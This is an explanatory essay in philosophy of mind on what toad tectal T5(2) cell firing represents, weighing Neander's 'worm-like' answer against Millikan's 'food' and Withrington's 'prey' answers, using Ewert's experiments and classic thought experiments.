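Another kind of learning shows that a toad's brain can register details that make no difference to whether an object counts as worm-like or as an antiworm. If a worm-like dummy with stripes or spots circles a toad repeatedly without providing a meal, the toad stops responding. But if the experimenter then replaces it with a worm-like dummy of the same size with different markings, the toad may start hunting again at full strength, depending on which dummy comes first. Some memory of the first dummy can last for up to 24 hours. This learning also depends on the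 ventromedial pallium.

### One cell or many?

Ewert and colleagues call a cell *selective* if it responds much more to some shapes than to others, and *specific* if it responds only to a single configuration. They describe the T5(2) cells as selective and report finding no specific cells anywhere in the visual pathway. The T5(2) cells are therefore not strictly worm detectors.

Ewert prefers the name "prey detectors", where "prey" covers a range of small animals that move in the direction of their long axis, including beetles, woodlice, millipedes and worms. He identifies this range through the strip tests, by what toads turn towards and try to catch. Philosophers have since asked whether the name also describes what the cells represent.

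Ewert does not think a single T5(2) cell could trigger a snap. Each cell covers an area about 25° across, which is far too wide to aim the tongue. He suggests that toads locate prey more precisely by using groups of neighbouring cells whose areas overlap. T5(2) cells do send fibres to the parts of the hindbrain that control the jaw and tongue, but so do other kinds of tectal cell.

On his account, the toad's next action depends on which kinds of cell are active together. The toad turns towards the object if T5(2) cells fire along with T5(1) cells and T4 cells, which respond to movement almost anywhere in the visual field. It snaps if T5(2) cells fire along with cells that respond to close or approaching objects. In 1997 it was still unknown how the hindbrain converts these combinations into movements.

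T5(2) cells distinguish objects that are shaped and move like prey from other moving objects, while other cells provide the object's position and distance. An account of what T5(2) firing represents therefore doesn't have to include everything the toad needs to know to catch a worm.

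## How does Neander argue that the content is a small, dark, moving thing?

Neander argues that the firing of the T5(2) cells represents the properties that trigger it. Her first argument is based on the content scientists need to ascribe to the cells when they explain how toads see. Her second applies a general theory of perceptual content to the toad. She made the first argument in *Content for Cognitive Science* (2006), published the main parts of the theory in 2013, and brought the two together in *A Mark of the Mental*. She intends the arguments to be independent, so their agreement about the toad is supposed to support the theory.

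### Her exact content for the toad

The phrase "small, dark, moving thing" comes from discussions of the frog. In *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, Neander (2015) says that the content in the toad's case is something within certain size limits, elongated, and moving parallel to its longest axis, which she calls "worm-like" for short. The state with this content is a high rate of firing in the T5(2) cells, so one or two stray spikes are not enough.

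A cricket or a millipede can be worm-like in this sense, and a small frog or a mouse can be worm-like for a large toad. A worm can also fail to be worm-like, for example if someone stuns it, strings it up and moves it at right angles to its length.

The full content includes more than "worm-like". Different T5(2) cells respond to different parts of the visual field, so their firing also represents roughly where the worm-like thing is. The cells send signals to the motor system that start the toad's turn, so the same firing may also be an instruction to turn that way. Neander argues that these additions don't compete with "worm-like". The firing could represent correctly what is there but not where it is, and it could represent both correctly even if the toad then turned clumsily. "Worm-like" and "food" do compete, because firing at a worm-like piece of cardboard would be correct if the content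 were "worm-like" but a mistake if it were "food".

### What an explanation of toad vision needs

The argument from toad vision has four premises:

1. We should ascribe to a perceptual state the content that the sciences of perception need in order to explain how a perceptual capacity works.
2. Those sciences explain vision as information processing, in which the brain has to extract visual content from the image on the retina.
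3. A perceptual state must normally be causally sensitive to what it represents.
4. T5(2) cells are sensitive to an object's size, shape and motion, but not to its food value or its species.

If all four are true, the firing represents a certain combination of size, shape and motion.

Neander starts with perceptual capacities because other explanations don't depend on what the toad represents. An ecologist can say that toads prey on crickets without supposing that toads represent crickets as prey, since, as Neander says, only the ecologist needs a concept of prey. A biologist can explain how toads get enough to eat by saying that they recognise a certain combination of visible features, that things with those features are often nourishing, and that recognising them sets off a hunt. This explanation mentions food but doesn't require the toad to represent food. To explain how a toad recognises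 things, however, it matters what the toad recognises them as.

This assumes that content explains something. The philosopher Frances Egan treats content as a useful gloss on a causal process, and on views of this kind the right gloss depends on what researchers want to explain. Neander replies that wanting to explain one thing and not another is itself a mental state with content, so the view leaves some content unaccounted for. She admits that someone could take this view of states inside the brain while accepting that whole people really do think about things, but they would still need an account of people's thoughts. She also doubts that ascribing content could remain useful in the long run if it didn't correspond to anything real. The dispute continues, and Heemskerk (2025) defends the explanatory role of content against Egan in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*.

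The premise about information processing comes from mainstream vision science. *Seeing Past Causes* (Collier 2018) describes this approach as holding that the brain builds complex perceptual representations out of simple ones, starting from the stimulation of the retina. Neander infers that a visual system must represent an object's visible features before it can represent any invisible ones, such as its nutritional value, and she calls this a golden rule.

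By itself, the rule would allow the T5(2) cells to represent food if an earlier stage had already represented the object as worm-like. But in Ewert's circuit, the T5(2) cells are the first to combine the separate measures of an object's length and width. If their firing represented only food, the toad's visual system would go from length and width to food without ever representing the object as worm-like.

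People who reject the information-processing approach need not accept the rule. Followers of the psychologist James Gibson think that animals perceive what an object offers them, such as a chance to eat, without first representing its other features. Others think that the content we ascribe to an animal should make sense of its behaviour, as beliefs and desires make sense of ours. Neander finds the information-processing approach the most illuminating of the three, but she allows that no one may have discovered the best approach yet.

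The last two premises concern causal sensitivity. To explain how the toad's circuit works, we have to explain how certain patterns of light lead the T5(2) cells to fire. "Worm-like" is useful here because the balance of excitation and inhibition makes the cells sensitive to just that combination of features. Collier uses the red earthworm *Eisenia foetida* to show why "prey" is less useful. The worm is distasteful, and Collier doesn't count it as toad prey, but the T5(2) cells fire in response to it and the toad starts to hunt. Since the circuit responds to it as it does to any other worm, we can explain how the circuit works without mentioning whether the object is prey.

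But Collier points out that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished the steps of a process from the goal it serves. Worm-like features explain the circuit's steps, but explaining its goal requires mentioning prey, since the circuit is sensitive to those features only because things that have them are prey often enough. The argument therefore favours "worm-like" only if content is meant to explain how perception works, and not also why it works that way.

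### Is the argument circular?

In their review *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, Mendelovici and Bourget (2019) credit Neander with an argument for "worm-like" that doesn't depend on her theory. A conference abstract, *No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026), disputes this. It challenges Neander's suggestion that her theory's agreement with the contents scientists ascribe can help confirm the theory. The neuroscience shows that T5(2) cells respond to worm-like things. To conclude that they represent worm-like things, we have to add that a state must be causally sensitive to what it represents. According to the abstract, this premise comes from Neander's theory, so the toad can't provide an independent test of the theory.

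Scientists' own descriptions vary, so they wouldn't provide a better test. The abstract gives the example of the A2 cells in the moth's auditory system, which one study connects with the echolocation calls of bats, another with the risk of being eaten by a bat, and a third with ultrasound. These descriptions differ in much the same way as the candidates for the toad, since ultrasound triggers the cells and the risk of being eaten makes responding to it useful. If we took scientists at their word about the toad, Ewert's preferred name, "prey detectors", would count against Neander.

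The objection seems right. Ewert's experiments support the claim about what T5(2) cells are sensitive to, but no experiment on toads could show that content requires sensitivity. The argument shows that if perceptual content has to be something the perceiver can respond to, "worm-like" is a better choice than "prey" or "food". Whether content must meet that condition depends on the wider case for Neander's theory.

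### Why combine information with functions?

Neander begins that wider case with what she calls her methodological argument. As Mendelovici and Bourget summarise it, cognitive scientists ascribe information-processing functions to parts of the brain, and these functions already have the two main characteristics of representation.

Neander uses information to explain how representations can be about something. On her simple causal account, an event carries information about whatever caused it, so if a worm makes the T5(2) cells fire, the firing carries information about the worm. But information of this kind can't be false, because if cardboard makes the cells fire, the firing carries information about the cardboard and none about a worm.

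The other characteristic is that representations can be wrong. Neander explains this using functions, because a part of the brain can fail to perform its function. If a visual system has the function of carrying information about one kind of thing, and something else sets it off, we have a basis for saying that its representation is wrong.

Neander argues that scientists rely on functions of this kind whenever they study damaged brains to learn how healthy ones work, because this requires distinguishing normal from impaired operation. She also claims that cognitive science treats cognition as information processing. Martinez reports that she gives no detailed examples to support this claim, but he considers it largely uncontroversial.

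Mendelovici and Bourget object that the conclusion is too strong. Even if brains have information-processing functions, these may not be enough to make any state a representation. If they are enough, there may also be other ways for a state to represent something. The methodological argument is a reason to try building a theory from information and functions, but we still have to judge the theory by its results.

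### The causal theory of content

The core of the theory is a single condition, which Martinez quotes in full. In slightly simpler words, it is:

> A sensory-perceptual representation R has the content "there's C" if and only if the system that produces R has the function of producing it in response to Cs, in virtue of their being C.

In the toad, R is the rapid firing of the T5(2) cells, the system is the visual machinery that produces it, and C is the property of being worm-like. Neander also states the idea more briefly: "A sensory-perceptual representation refers to what is supposed to cause it."

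She adds a part for systems that represent a range of values, such as different accelerations, with a matching range of internal states. These states represent the values partly because the similarities and differences among the states mirror those among the values. The argument about the toad doesn't depend on this addition.

### Response functions

The condition assumes that a system can have the function of responding to something. Millikan and David Papineau, another early defender of teleosemantics, argued against such theories. On the selected-effects account, functions are effects, but a worm that makes T5(2) cells fire is a cause of the firing. So they concluded that if content depends on a representation's function, it must depend on what the representation does, not on what causes it.

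Neander agrees that functions are selected effects, but argues that they can involve causes too. Something responds to a cause when that cause makes it do something, and natural selection can favour a disposition to respond in this way. Martinez reports Neander's example of melatonin, a hormone that makes animals sleepy. Many animals do better if they produce melatonin when the light dims than if they produce it when the light brightens, or at random. The hormone is the same in each case, so the advantage comes from producing it in response to the right cause. Neander uses the term *response function* for the function of doing something in response to a given kind of cause.

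The toad's visual system has one as well. T5(2) cells that fired at random would have made ancestral toads snap at nothing. Firing helped those toads because it was a response to things that were often worth catching.

The philosopher Nicholas Shea (2007) offers another answer to Millikan and Papineau. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he allowed that functions concern only effects, but held that a theory of content can add a separate requirement about information. Neander's reply is more ambitious because it makes responding to a cause part of the function itself.

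Martinez finds her reply compelling, but he points out that Millikan had already described functions of this kind in 1984, using the example of the mechanism that changes a chameleon's skin colour to match whatever it is sitting on. Neander acknowledges this in a footnote. The two sides therefore agree that response functions exist but disagree about whether they determine content, so an opponent can accept everything Neander says about melatonin and still hold that the toad represents food.

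Martinez also warns against inferring a product's function too quickly from its producer's function. A gland may have the function of producing melatonin at night, but it doesn't follow that melatonin has the function of carrying information about the time of day. Melatonin's function may just be to cause sleepiness. Neander avoids this mistake because, when she says that a representation has the function of carrying information about Cs, she means only that the system has the function of producing it in response to Cs.

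### Responding to one property and not another

When a worm crawls past a toad, it makes the T5(2) cells fire. The worm is food, but under Neander's condition the cells don't count as responding to food, because of the phrase "in virtue of their being C".

Only some of a thing's properties are responsible for a given effect. In Sober's toy, the balls got through the holes because of their size, not their colour. Ewert's tests with cardboard show that a worm likewise makes the T5(2) cells fire because of its size, shape and motion, not its food value.

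Neander's next step is that a disposition can be selected for only if some ancestors had it. The visual systems of ancestral toads were not causally sensitive to nutritional value, so Neander concludes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that they can't have been selected for that sensitivity. They were sensitive to worm-like things, and selection favoured this sensitivity because such things were often nutritious. The nutritional value of these things explains why the response function evolved, but it isn't part of the content.

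This would still be true if every worm-like thing in the toad's habitat were food and all food were worm-like. The two properties would always occur together, but only being worm-like would make the cells fire.

The same reasoning applies to the chain of effects for which the detector was selected. Getting food is one of the detector's functions, but the nutrients affect the toad only after it snaps, whereas the object's shape and motion make the cells fire before the snap. Neander's theory bases content only on the properties that the system has the function of responding to, so the content does not include being food.

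The theory also excludes more specific contents, such as "food that is not infected". Infected prey may not have benefited ancestral toads, but the toads' visual systems didn't respond to whether prey was infected.

Neander extends the argument to "grue", a property that philosophers invented. In Martinez's version, something is grue if it is green and someone has observed it before 2040, or else if it is blue. Every green thing that our ancestors saw was therefore also grue. But a visual system that responded to things because they were grue would have to be set up to respond differently from 2040 onwards. A system that can't track the date can't do that, so it responds to things because they are green.

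### Is causation precise enough?

On this theory, content can only be as determinate as the facts about which properties cause a response. Martinez argues that these facts are not very determinate, because what we call a cause depends on the context. In some contexts, it seems correct to say that a toad's visual system responds to bugs *by* responding to their visible features. Lettvin and colleagues, for example, described the frog as having a system for detecting bugs. If the toad's system responds to bugs, Neander's condition would allow "bug" as a content.

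Neander sometimes uses a stricter test, based on what a normal toad can actually discriminate and not on capacities it only approximates. By this test, the toad doesn't respond to bugs as such, since it can't distinguish them from suitable pieces of cardboard. Martinez suspects that the test will cause trouble elsewhere, because T5(2) cells carry at least as much information about patterns of light on the retina as about visible features of bugs. This is the distality problem again, which Neander solves separately with her distality principle. The stricter test still clearly favors "worm-like" over "food", and Ewert's cardboard experiments applied something very close to it.

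According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Green (2017) argues that Neander's version of the causal requirement gives the wrong content even for a visible property, movement. We seem to see an object move from one place to the next, but on Green's reading of the requirement, our visual state represents only that something is in the first place and then that something is in the next. If the same applied to toads, it would threaten Neander's own description of the content, which includes movement.

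Ganson (2021) raises a different difficulty about distance, which visual systems estimate partly from cues that are correlated with it but not causally connected to it. If the resulting perceptual states represent distance, they represent a property that plays no part in causing them. This would undermine the premise that content requires causal sensitivity, but it wouldn't by itself show that toads represent food.

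### Can the toad still be wrong?

On Neander's view, a healthy toad that snaps at a worm-like strip of cardboard has represented it correctly. But a toad can still misrepresent, because an electrode or damage to the pretectum can make its T5(2) cells fire when nothing worm-like is there.

Neander also gives a case in which an animal is wrong about something edible. Suppose a toad with neurological damage sees a stunned cricket moving at right angles to the cricket's length, and the toad's T5(2) cells fire. The firing is correct if it represents food, because toads eat crickets, but mistaken if it represents something worm-like, even though the toad may get a meal.

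Errors can occur without brain damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person's visual state for red would misrepresent if a colour-contrast illusion caused it when nothing red was there. A healthy toad that snaps at a motionless object after moving its head makes a comparable mistake.

Many people will still feel that the cardboard fools the toad. Neander can explain this by distinguishing the toad's hunting from its seeing. The toad correctly recognised the cardboard's features, but its hunt failed because features that usually lead to food didn't this time. How convincing this is depends on whether the toad can be fooled without representing anything falsely.

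Neander's theory does rule out one kind of error, in which a healthy perceptual system makes the same mistake every time. Mendelovici and Bourget think such reliable misrepresentation could happen, and offer colour as a possible example. Our visual systems respond to the way surfaces reflect light, but arguably our experiences represent colours as simple properties, which are quite different from ways of reflecting light. If so, our colour experiences misrepresent surfaces even when our eyes and brains work perfectly. On Neander's theory, these experiences represent what they have the function of responding to, which is the way surfaces reflect light, so they are normally correct. Mendelovici and Bourget suspect she would deny that this sort of reliable misrepresentation is possible.

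### From the toad's brain to everyday experience

Neander's theory covers only the contents of nonconceptual sensory-perceptual representations, not those of thoughts, beliefs and desires. Roughly, a representation is nonconceptual if an animal can have it without the concepts it would need to think the same thing. For example, a toad's visual system might represent an object as elongated even if the toad can't think about length.

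The restriction protects the theory from some obvious counterexamples. Millikan and others have pointed out that tomorrow has never caused anyone to think about tomorrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that this would refute a causal theory of all mental content, but not Neander's, because a thought about tomorrow isn't a sensory-perceptual representation. The restriction also leaves most of human thought unexplained. Neander assumes that most other representations ultimately derive their content from perceptual ones, perhaps along with some core concepts, but how they do so would still have to be explained.

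The restriction also limits her conclusion to what a toad's visual system represents when its T5(2) cells fire. Her conclusion doesn't rule out that some other state of the toad, such as one involved in hunger or learning, represents food.

Mendelovici and Bourget doubt that the theory applies even as widely as Neander intends. Her book introduces its subject with familiar experiences, such as tasting coffee, remembering a beach and imagining a walk on Mars. But most of its argument is about subpersonal states, which belong to parts of the brain and need not be conscious. They argue that the principles about information processing may be right for those states but not for conscious perception, and that colour experience might be an example.

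Neander argues that the states described in cognitive science count as representations in the ordinary sense because they can be in error. Mendelovici and Bourget reply that the possibility of error may be necessary for representation but isn't obviously sufficient. On theories of content that Neander rejects, such as a later theory of Fodor's, a state can also occur when the thing the theory relates it to is absent. She doesn't think this is enough to give the state content.

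She also appeals to the way we describe beliefs. Someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, although both names refer to Venus. Neander thinks that descriptions of what a visual system represents are sensitive to wording in the same way. But Mendelovici and Bourget note reasons to doubt whether this sensitivity is sufficient for representation either.

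Their complaint does little to weaken Neander's claim about the toad, because the debate over T5(2) firing was always about a subpersonal state. It matters more if we want to use the toad as a model for human experience. Someone could accept that a toad's midbrain represents worm-like things because it has the function of responding to them, and still need an argument that tasting coffee gets its content the same way.

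## Why do others hold that the toad represents food?

Neander's theory bases the content on what makes the T5(2) cells fire, whereas Ruth Millikan's bases it on what happens after they fire. The cells may fire in the same way at a worm and at a drifting scrap, but the toad gets a meal only from the worm. For Millikan, the firing represents the condition that had to hold for it to help ancestral toads, which was that there was food where they snapped.

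### What the consumer needs

Most of the writers on this side discuss frogs and flies, but their arguments apply equally to toads. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains how Millikan finds a representation's content. Applied to the toad, her method has four steps:

1. Find the consumer. Here it is the machinery that turns the toad and launches the snap.
2. Work out the consumer's function from what it did for earlier toads, which was to feed them.
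3. Consider only the past occasions when it did feed them, because these explain why toads still have it.
4. Ask what the firing had to correspond to on those occasions for the snap to provide a meal. The answer is the content.

The content is therefore a *benefit condition*, a condition that must hold for the animal to benefit from acting on the state. Millikan calls it a "Normal" condition, with a capital N because it need not be usual.

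A representation may stand for something that seldom triggers it. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, discusses vervet monkeys, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that clouds and aeroplanes cause most of their eagle calls. Looking up for no reason does a monkey very little harm, while missing an eagle could kill it, so natural selection might well favour monkeys that call readily. The call would still mean "eagle", because looking up helped only when an eagle was there.

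A lucky success doesn't make a representation true either. In another of Papineau's examples, a thirsty monkey sets off for a stream that has dried up and comes across a pool on the way. The monkey gets water, but its belief about the stream was false. Similarly, a toad might lunge at a scrap and happen to catch a beetle behind it. The toad would get a meal, but not in the way that explains why toads have a prey-catching system.

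### From "edible bug" to "frog food"

In 1990, Millikan wrote that the frog's detector is supposed to go along with the presence of "an edible bug", but a year later she wrote that its firing means "frog food". Withrington argues that her theory requires this change. Catching bugs helped frogs only because bugs are nourishing, so the consumer needed food. Carolyn Price, who developed a similar theory in 2001, also concludes that frogs represent "nutritious objects", because flies matter to frogs only for their biochemical properties.

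It is hard to see why the reasoning should stop at food. Withrington applies it to common marmosets, small monkeys that make a particular call when they see insects but not when they see fruit. Other marmosets respond by searching for insects. Insects provide much of the marmosets' protein, which is probably why marmosets have a separate call for them. The reasoning that leads from "edible bug" to "frog food" implies that the call should mean "protein-rich objects", but the researchers who study it say it signals insect food.

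Papineau tries to stop the reasoning earlier, at the insect. He considers a state that leads a consumer to behave in a way whose purpose is to achieve some end. On his view, the state represents whatever condition ensures that the behaviour achieves that end. But the frog's snap, like the antelopes' haemoglobin, serves a series of ends, from catching an insect to digesting it and eventually reproducing. If the relevant end were reproduction, the state would represent a "reproduction enhancer".

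Papineau chooses among these ends using the notion of a *specific function*, which he takes from Neander's 1995 paper. A heart helps to supply the body with oxygen, but its specific function is to pump blood. If the lungs fail, the heart has still done its own job. Likewise, the prey-catching system has done its job once the frog has caught the insect, even if the frog can't swallow or digest it. Papineau concludes that the state represents a flying insect. He had previously thought its content was indeterminate, because the signal seemed to belong equally to the systems for catching, swallowing and digesting prey.

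So one of the founders of the benefit-based approach doesn't think the frog represents food. But his argument picks out a stage in the process, the catch. The frog catches something that is small and dark, an insect, and food all at once, so the horizontal indeterminacy remains.

Papineau excludes "small, dark thing" because catching a speck of mud brings no advantage. But catching an insect that the frog can't digest brings no advantage either, and he doesn't count that as a failure of the prey-catching system. Neander used specific functions to reach "small, dark thing" in the same 1995 paper. Papineau says she wrongly assumed that a healthy system can't fail merely because its surroundings are unhelpful. He may be right, but he still needs to explain why the system fails when the frog catches mud but not when it catches an insect it can't digest.

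### Making sense of what an animal does

Price has another argument for food. She thinks we ascribe content to an animal to show why its behaviour is appropriate. It makes sense for a hungry toad to snap at something because it is food, but much less sense for it to do so because the thing is elongated and moving lengthwise, unless we add that such things are usually food.

This fits people well, and Papineau's earlier work offers one way to spell it out. On his account, a desire represents the result it has the function of bringing about, and a belief represents whatever must be true for the resulting action to satisfy the desire. If someone who wants food goes to the fridge because of a certain belief, the belief's content is that there is food in the fridge.

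Frogs are probably different. Papineau cites research suggesting that they have no general system in which belief-like states serve desires. One channel of visual information guides a frog's snapping, another guides it round obstacles and a third makes it jump away from looming threats. Damage to the visual system can disrupt one of these abilities without affecting the others. Ewert found that hunger changes how strongly a toad's T5(2) cells respond, but this is much less than having a desire for food that could combine with many different beliefs. If toads don't act for reasons, it is unclear why the content of their visual states should have to give them a reason to act.

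Papineau can partly answer Neander's main objection to food as the content, which is that it doesn't fit the way scientists explain vision. The consumer of an early visual state is often another part of the visual system, which uses the state to build a more complex representation. A state that detects edges represents edges because the next stage uses it in a way that works only if there are edges. On a benefit-based theory, then, the earlier cells in Ewert's circuit could represent an object's length and width. Neander could still object that, on this theory, the toad's visual system goes straight from representing length and width to representing food.

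### Creatures that climb towards red

The philosopher Paul Pietroski published the best-known counterexample to benefit-based theories in 1992. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimus. A mutation gives some of them a brain state that occurs in response to red. These kimus enjoy the sensation, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see something red, such as the rising sun. Their predators, the snorfs, hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it keeps kimus away from the snorfs.

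It seems natural to say that the new state represents red. But seeing red helped the kimus survive only by taking them to places without snorfs. On Millikan's theory, the state therefore represents a snorf-free area, and nothing in a kimu's brain represents red. Pietroski thinks the kimus' behaviour shows this is wrong. If someone planted a red flag in a crowd of snorfs, the kimus would eagerly go to it. A kimu living today might never have seen a snorf and might be unable to recognise one.

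Millikan accepts that the state means something like "fewer snorfs this way". She thinks we shouldn't confuse the properties a state represents with the properties that cause it. Otherwise, she asks, how could a tortoise think there is food in a certain direction, when it can't see whether something is nutritious? This is a fair challenge to causal theories, at least as accounts of thought in general. People can think about water without detecting its chemical composition, so a complete theory has to explain how thoughts can be about more than what we can detect.

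Price also accepts the snorf-free content, because avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than wanting to look at something red. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that wanting to watch a sunrise is reason enough to climb one. The flag is also awkward for Price. If kimus run towards it because they represent the place as free of snorfs, we have to assume that they can't represent snorfs correctly whenever something red is nearby.

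Papineau's reply is better. He suspects that we read too much into the story by imagining that kimus have colour vision like ours. If the state also helped them find apples and avoid blood, a benefit-based theory might well imply that it represents red, since redness could be what these uses had in common. If the state only sends kimus up hills and away from snorfs, "snorf-free" is a less strange description. The toad's T5(2) cells are closer to this second case, because their firing mainly serves to catch prey. But Papineau's reply implies that a state's content could change when an animal evolved a new use for it, even if the animal's eyes and the state's causes stayed the same. On Neander's theory, the content would not change.

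Real animals can be like kimus. Withrington notes that some species encounter fewer predators because of the habitat they choose, and biologists deny that this involves recognising predators or their absence. Millikan could agree with the biologists and still say that the animals represent safety, because on her theory an animal can represent something it can't recognise. The disagreement is about that claim.

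### Oxygen, infected flies and hoverflies

The "food" answer also has a problem, because food in front of a frog was never enough for the frog to benefit. The frog also needed oxygen and gravity, but we wouldn't say that it represents "food in the presence of oxygen and gravity".

Millikan can reply that content includes only conditions that vary with the representation. This excludes constant background conditions such as the oxygen in the air, which stays the same as a frog's detector switches on and off. But it doesn't exclude the light reflected from a fly, which comes and goes with the fly and without which the frog can't catch the fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore doubts that Millikan has fully solved the distality problem.

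Millikan's theory also faces the output problem. An infected fly or a nearby crow could make a snap harmful, so the content seems to become "food that isn't infected, with no crow nearby".

Neander made the same objection in 1995, using one of Millikan's examples. Millikan had written that the state a male hoverfly uses to detect mates represents a female hoverfly. But chasing a female helped to pass on the detector only if she was fertile and survived long enough to reproduce. Neander argued that, by Millikan's own method, the state should represent something like "fertile females that will not be eaten soon". Withrington extends the objection to the vervets. A leopard that has just eaten and has no cubs to feed is no immediate danger, so climbing a tree brings no benefit. The leopard call should then mean "leopard that is hungry or has cubs to feed".

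In 2004, Millikan replied that the male's detector would represent fertility only if it were sensitive to "recurrent natural signs" of fertility, and that it has no such signs to use. This reply changes her theory considerably. In 1989 she had said that how an animal produces a representation is irrelevant to its content, but the 2004 reply makes content depend partly on what the producer is sensitive to.

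Nicholas Shea adds a similar requirement, the *input condition*, to the benefit-based approach. The state must also have correlated with its content. Unlike Neander, Shea doesn't require the represented property to cause the state, so his 2018 book still includes being nutritious among the properties that the frog represents.

Martínez and Withrington object that correlation is too weak to exclude the unwanted details. For example, the invented toad's cells from earlier fired at 50 of the 100 objects it met: all 45 prey animals, 40 of them healthy, and 5 worm-like scraps.

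| Property | Chance that any object has it | Chance that an object has it if the cells fire |
|---|---|---|
| prey | 45% | 90% |
| healthy prey | 40% | 80% |

When the toad's detector fires, the object is twice as likely to be prey, and also twice as likely to be healthy prey. If a correlation is enough for "prey" to qualify as the content, "healthy prey" qualifies too, although the toad can't tell healthy prey from infected prey. Similarly, a male hoverfly that chases females will chase a fertile one more often than if he chased passing objects at random, so his detector's activity correlates with fertile females.

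We could apply a stricter test by checking whether the firing adds any information about an animal's health once we know that it is prey. It doesn't, because the cells fire at all the prey, healthy or not. This test excludes health from the content, as Millikan would want, but it also excludes prey. Of the 50 worm-like objects, 45 are prey, and the cells fire at all 50. Once we know that an object is worm-like, the firing adds no information about whether it is prey, let alone whether it is nutritious.

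This seems to be the most serious difficulty for the view that the toad represents food. If a theory requires only a correlation, it allows contents that are too specific. If it requires the toad to distinguish things that have the property from similar things that don't, it leads to Neander's answer. Someone defending the food view needs a requirement of intermediate strength, and a reason for it that doesn't assume food is the right answer.

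### A chance to catch and swallow

Millikan has since tentatively proposed a different answer in *Teleosemantics and the Frogs*, which appeared online in 2023. According to Withrington, she suggests that the frog's state represents a "no-choice affordance" of "catching and swallowing". An affordance is something an animal's surroundings allow it to do. She thinks the state may not represent a small moving object, a fly or food, because no consumer in the frog uses information about what the object is.

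If this is right, the dispute over the three candidates rests on a mistake, because according to each of them the cells represent what kind of thing is there. On this proposal, the cells of Ewert's toads misrepresented the situation because the toads could not catch the cardboard outside their glass vessel. The cells would also have misrepresented a real worm outside the glass, whereas according to all three candidates that representation would be correct. By the same reasoning, a frog's response to a pellet it can catch and swallow would seem to be no mistake.

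Withrington doubts that Millikan would accept this last verdict. Millikan could avoid it by saying that the chance to catch and swallow something counts only if the thing is nourishing, but then the content seems to involve food again. If she accepts it, she gives up the claim her theory was best known for, that a frog snapping at a pellet misrepresents it as food.

Millikan could leave food out of the content and keep her method, since the content would still depend on what the consumer needs and not on what causes the state. The tongue needs something within reach, and the throat needs something small enough to swallow. The stomach needs food, but the firing has no further role by the time the object gets there. This gives her a possible reason to leave food out without adopting Neander's requirement that a state be causally sensitive to what it represents. But it also makes the relation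 between content and benefit less clear, because a pellet can be within reach and small enough to swallow without doing the frog any good.

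## Could the toad represent prey animals instead?

Biologists commonly say that toads recognise prey. This answer falls between Neander's and Millikan's, and Withrington defends it in *Frogs recognize prey* (2024) and in his later paper on animal signals. On his view, a frog or toad represents the presence of an animal of a kind it hunts.

### What biologists mean by "recognised as prey"

Neander and Schulte both tried to base their answers on biology, Neander on Ewert's work with toads and Schulte, in a 2012 paper, on David Ingle's work with frogs. Withrington agrees with this aim but thinks they misread the science. Ingle writes about the mechanisms "by which food is recognized", and explains that he means how frogs pick out suitable prey. Ewert writes that activity in certain tectal cells indicates that an object is "recognized as prey", and that a toad interprets a dummy "as a prey animal".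 So the scientists describe toads and frogs as recognising small moving things as prey, rather than recognising prey as small moving things.

On this reading, "prey" is what the toad recognises, the prey's shape and movement explain how the toad recognises it, and its food value explains why the ability evolved. If so, Ewert's discovery that toads rely on shape and movement doesn't show that they recognise only shape and movement. A birdwatcher may identify a robin by its red breast, but we wouldn't say that she has recognised only a red breast. However, she has other ways to check and would change her mind if the robin turned out to be a toy, whereas the circuit that drives the toad's T5(2) cells has no second check.

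Withrington is right about how biologists talk. The review *Evolutionary aspects of self- and world consciousness in vertebrates* describes toads as interpreting a worm-like stripe as prey. *The Use of Cognition by Amphibians Confronting Environmental Change* says that toads consider small moving objects on the ground to be potential prey.

But this wording is too loose to settle a dispute about exactly what the toad represents. Ingle's switch from "food" to "prey" suggests that he wasn't trying to choose between them. If "recognised as prey" just means that the toad's brain has grouped the object with the things it hunts, Neander can accept it. The review also says that toads interpret an antiworm as a potential predator, although the toads in Ewert's tests mostly ignored antiworms and avoided large squares.

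Neander's case depends on what the circuit responds to, not on what Ewert calls it. Withrington allows that scientists may need contents like "small moving thing" to describe the steps of visual processing, and Neander ascribes content to the T5(2) cells for this purpose. Withrington's quotations are better evidence about the whole toad and its hunting than about these cells. To show that the cells' firing represents prey, he needs a theory of content that implies this.

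### The most important condition that is also a cause

Withrington calls his theory causal-behavioural teleosemantics. It combines a requirement from Millikan with one from Neander:

- The content must be a condition that held when acting on the state benefited the animal's ancestors.
- It must also have been among the causes of the state on those occasions, which makes it a *normal cause*.

Several conditions usually meet both requirements, so he ranks them. One condition is more important than another if it matters for an end that the other only helps to achieve. The content is the most important condition that is also a normal cause.

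He applies this to Fodor's simplified frog, which eats only flies. The frog gets nourishment by catching flies, catches flies by catching small moving objects, and catches those by snapping in response to small moving images on its retina.

| Present when the snap fed the frog | Importance | A normal cause of the state? |
|---|---|---|
| something nutritious | highest | no |
| a fly | second | yes |
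| a small moving object | third | yes |
| a small moving image on the retina | lowest | yes |

The frog therefore represents a fly. The retinal image is the least important condition, so the theory avoids the distality problem. Because the theory requires a cause, not just a correlation, it also excludes details such as whether the fly is infected, which are hard to exclude on Shea's and Millikan's versions.

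Most animals eat more than one thing, and Withrington accepts that the content is then a list. The marmosets' insect call, for example, means roughly "cricket or mealworm or…", and so on through the insects the system evolved to detect. For a toad, the list would include worms, beetles, woodlice and millipedes. This has an odd consequence for a toad released on an island whose beetles its ancestors never met. Unless "beetle" counts as a single item on the list, the toad would misrepresent every beetle it caught there, even if the beetles nourished it well.

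### Does being a worm make the cells fire?

The result depends on counting the fly as a cause of the frog's state. Withrington argues that, on the occasions that mattered for selection, the small moving image came from a small object that moved because it was a living fly. The fly's body and behaviour produced the movement, so we shouldn't end the causal explanation at the movement.

He excludes food value because frogs aren't causally sensitive to it. His evidence is that a frog can starve when surrounded by motionless food. But a frog would also starve when surrounded by motionless flies. If this evidence shows that being nutritious doesn't cause the state, it seems to show that being a fly doesn't cause it either.

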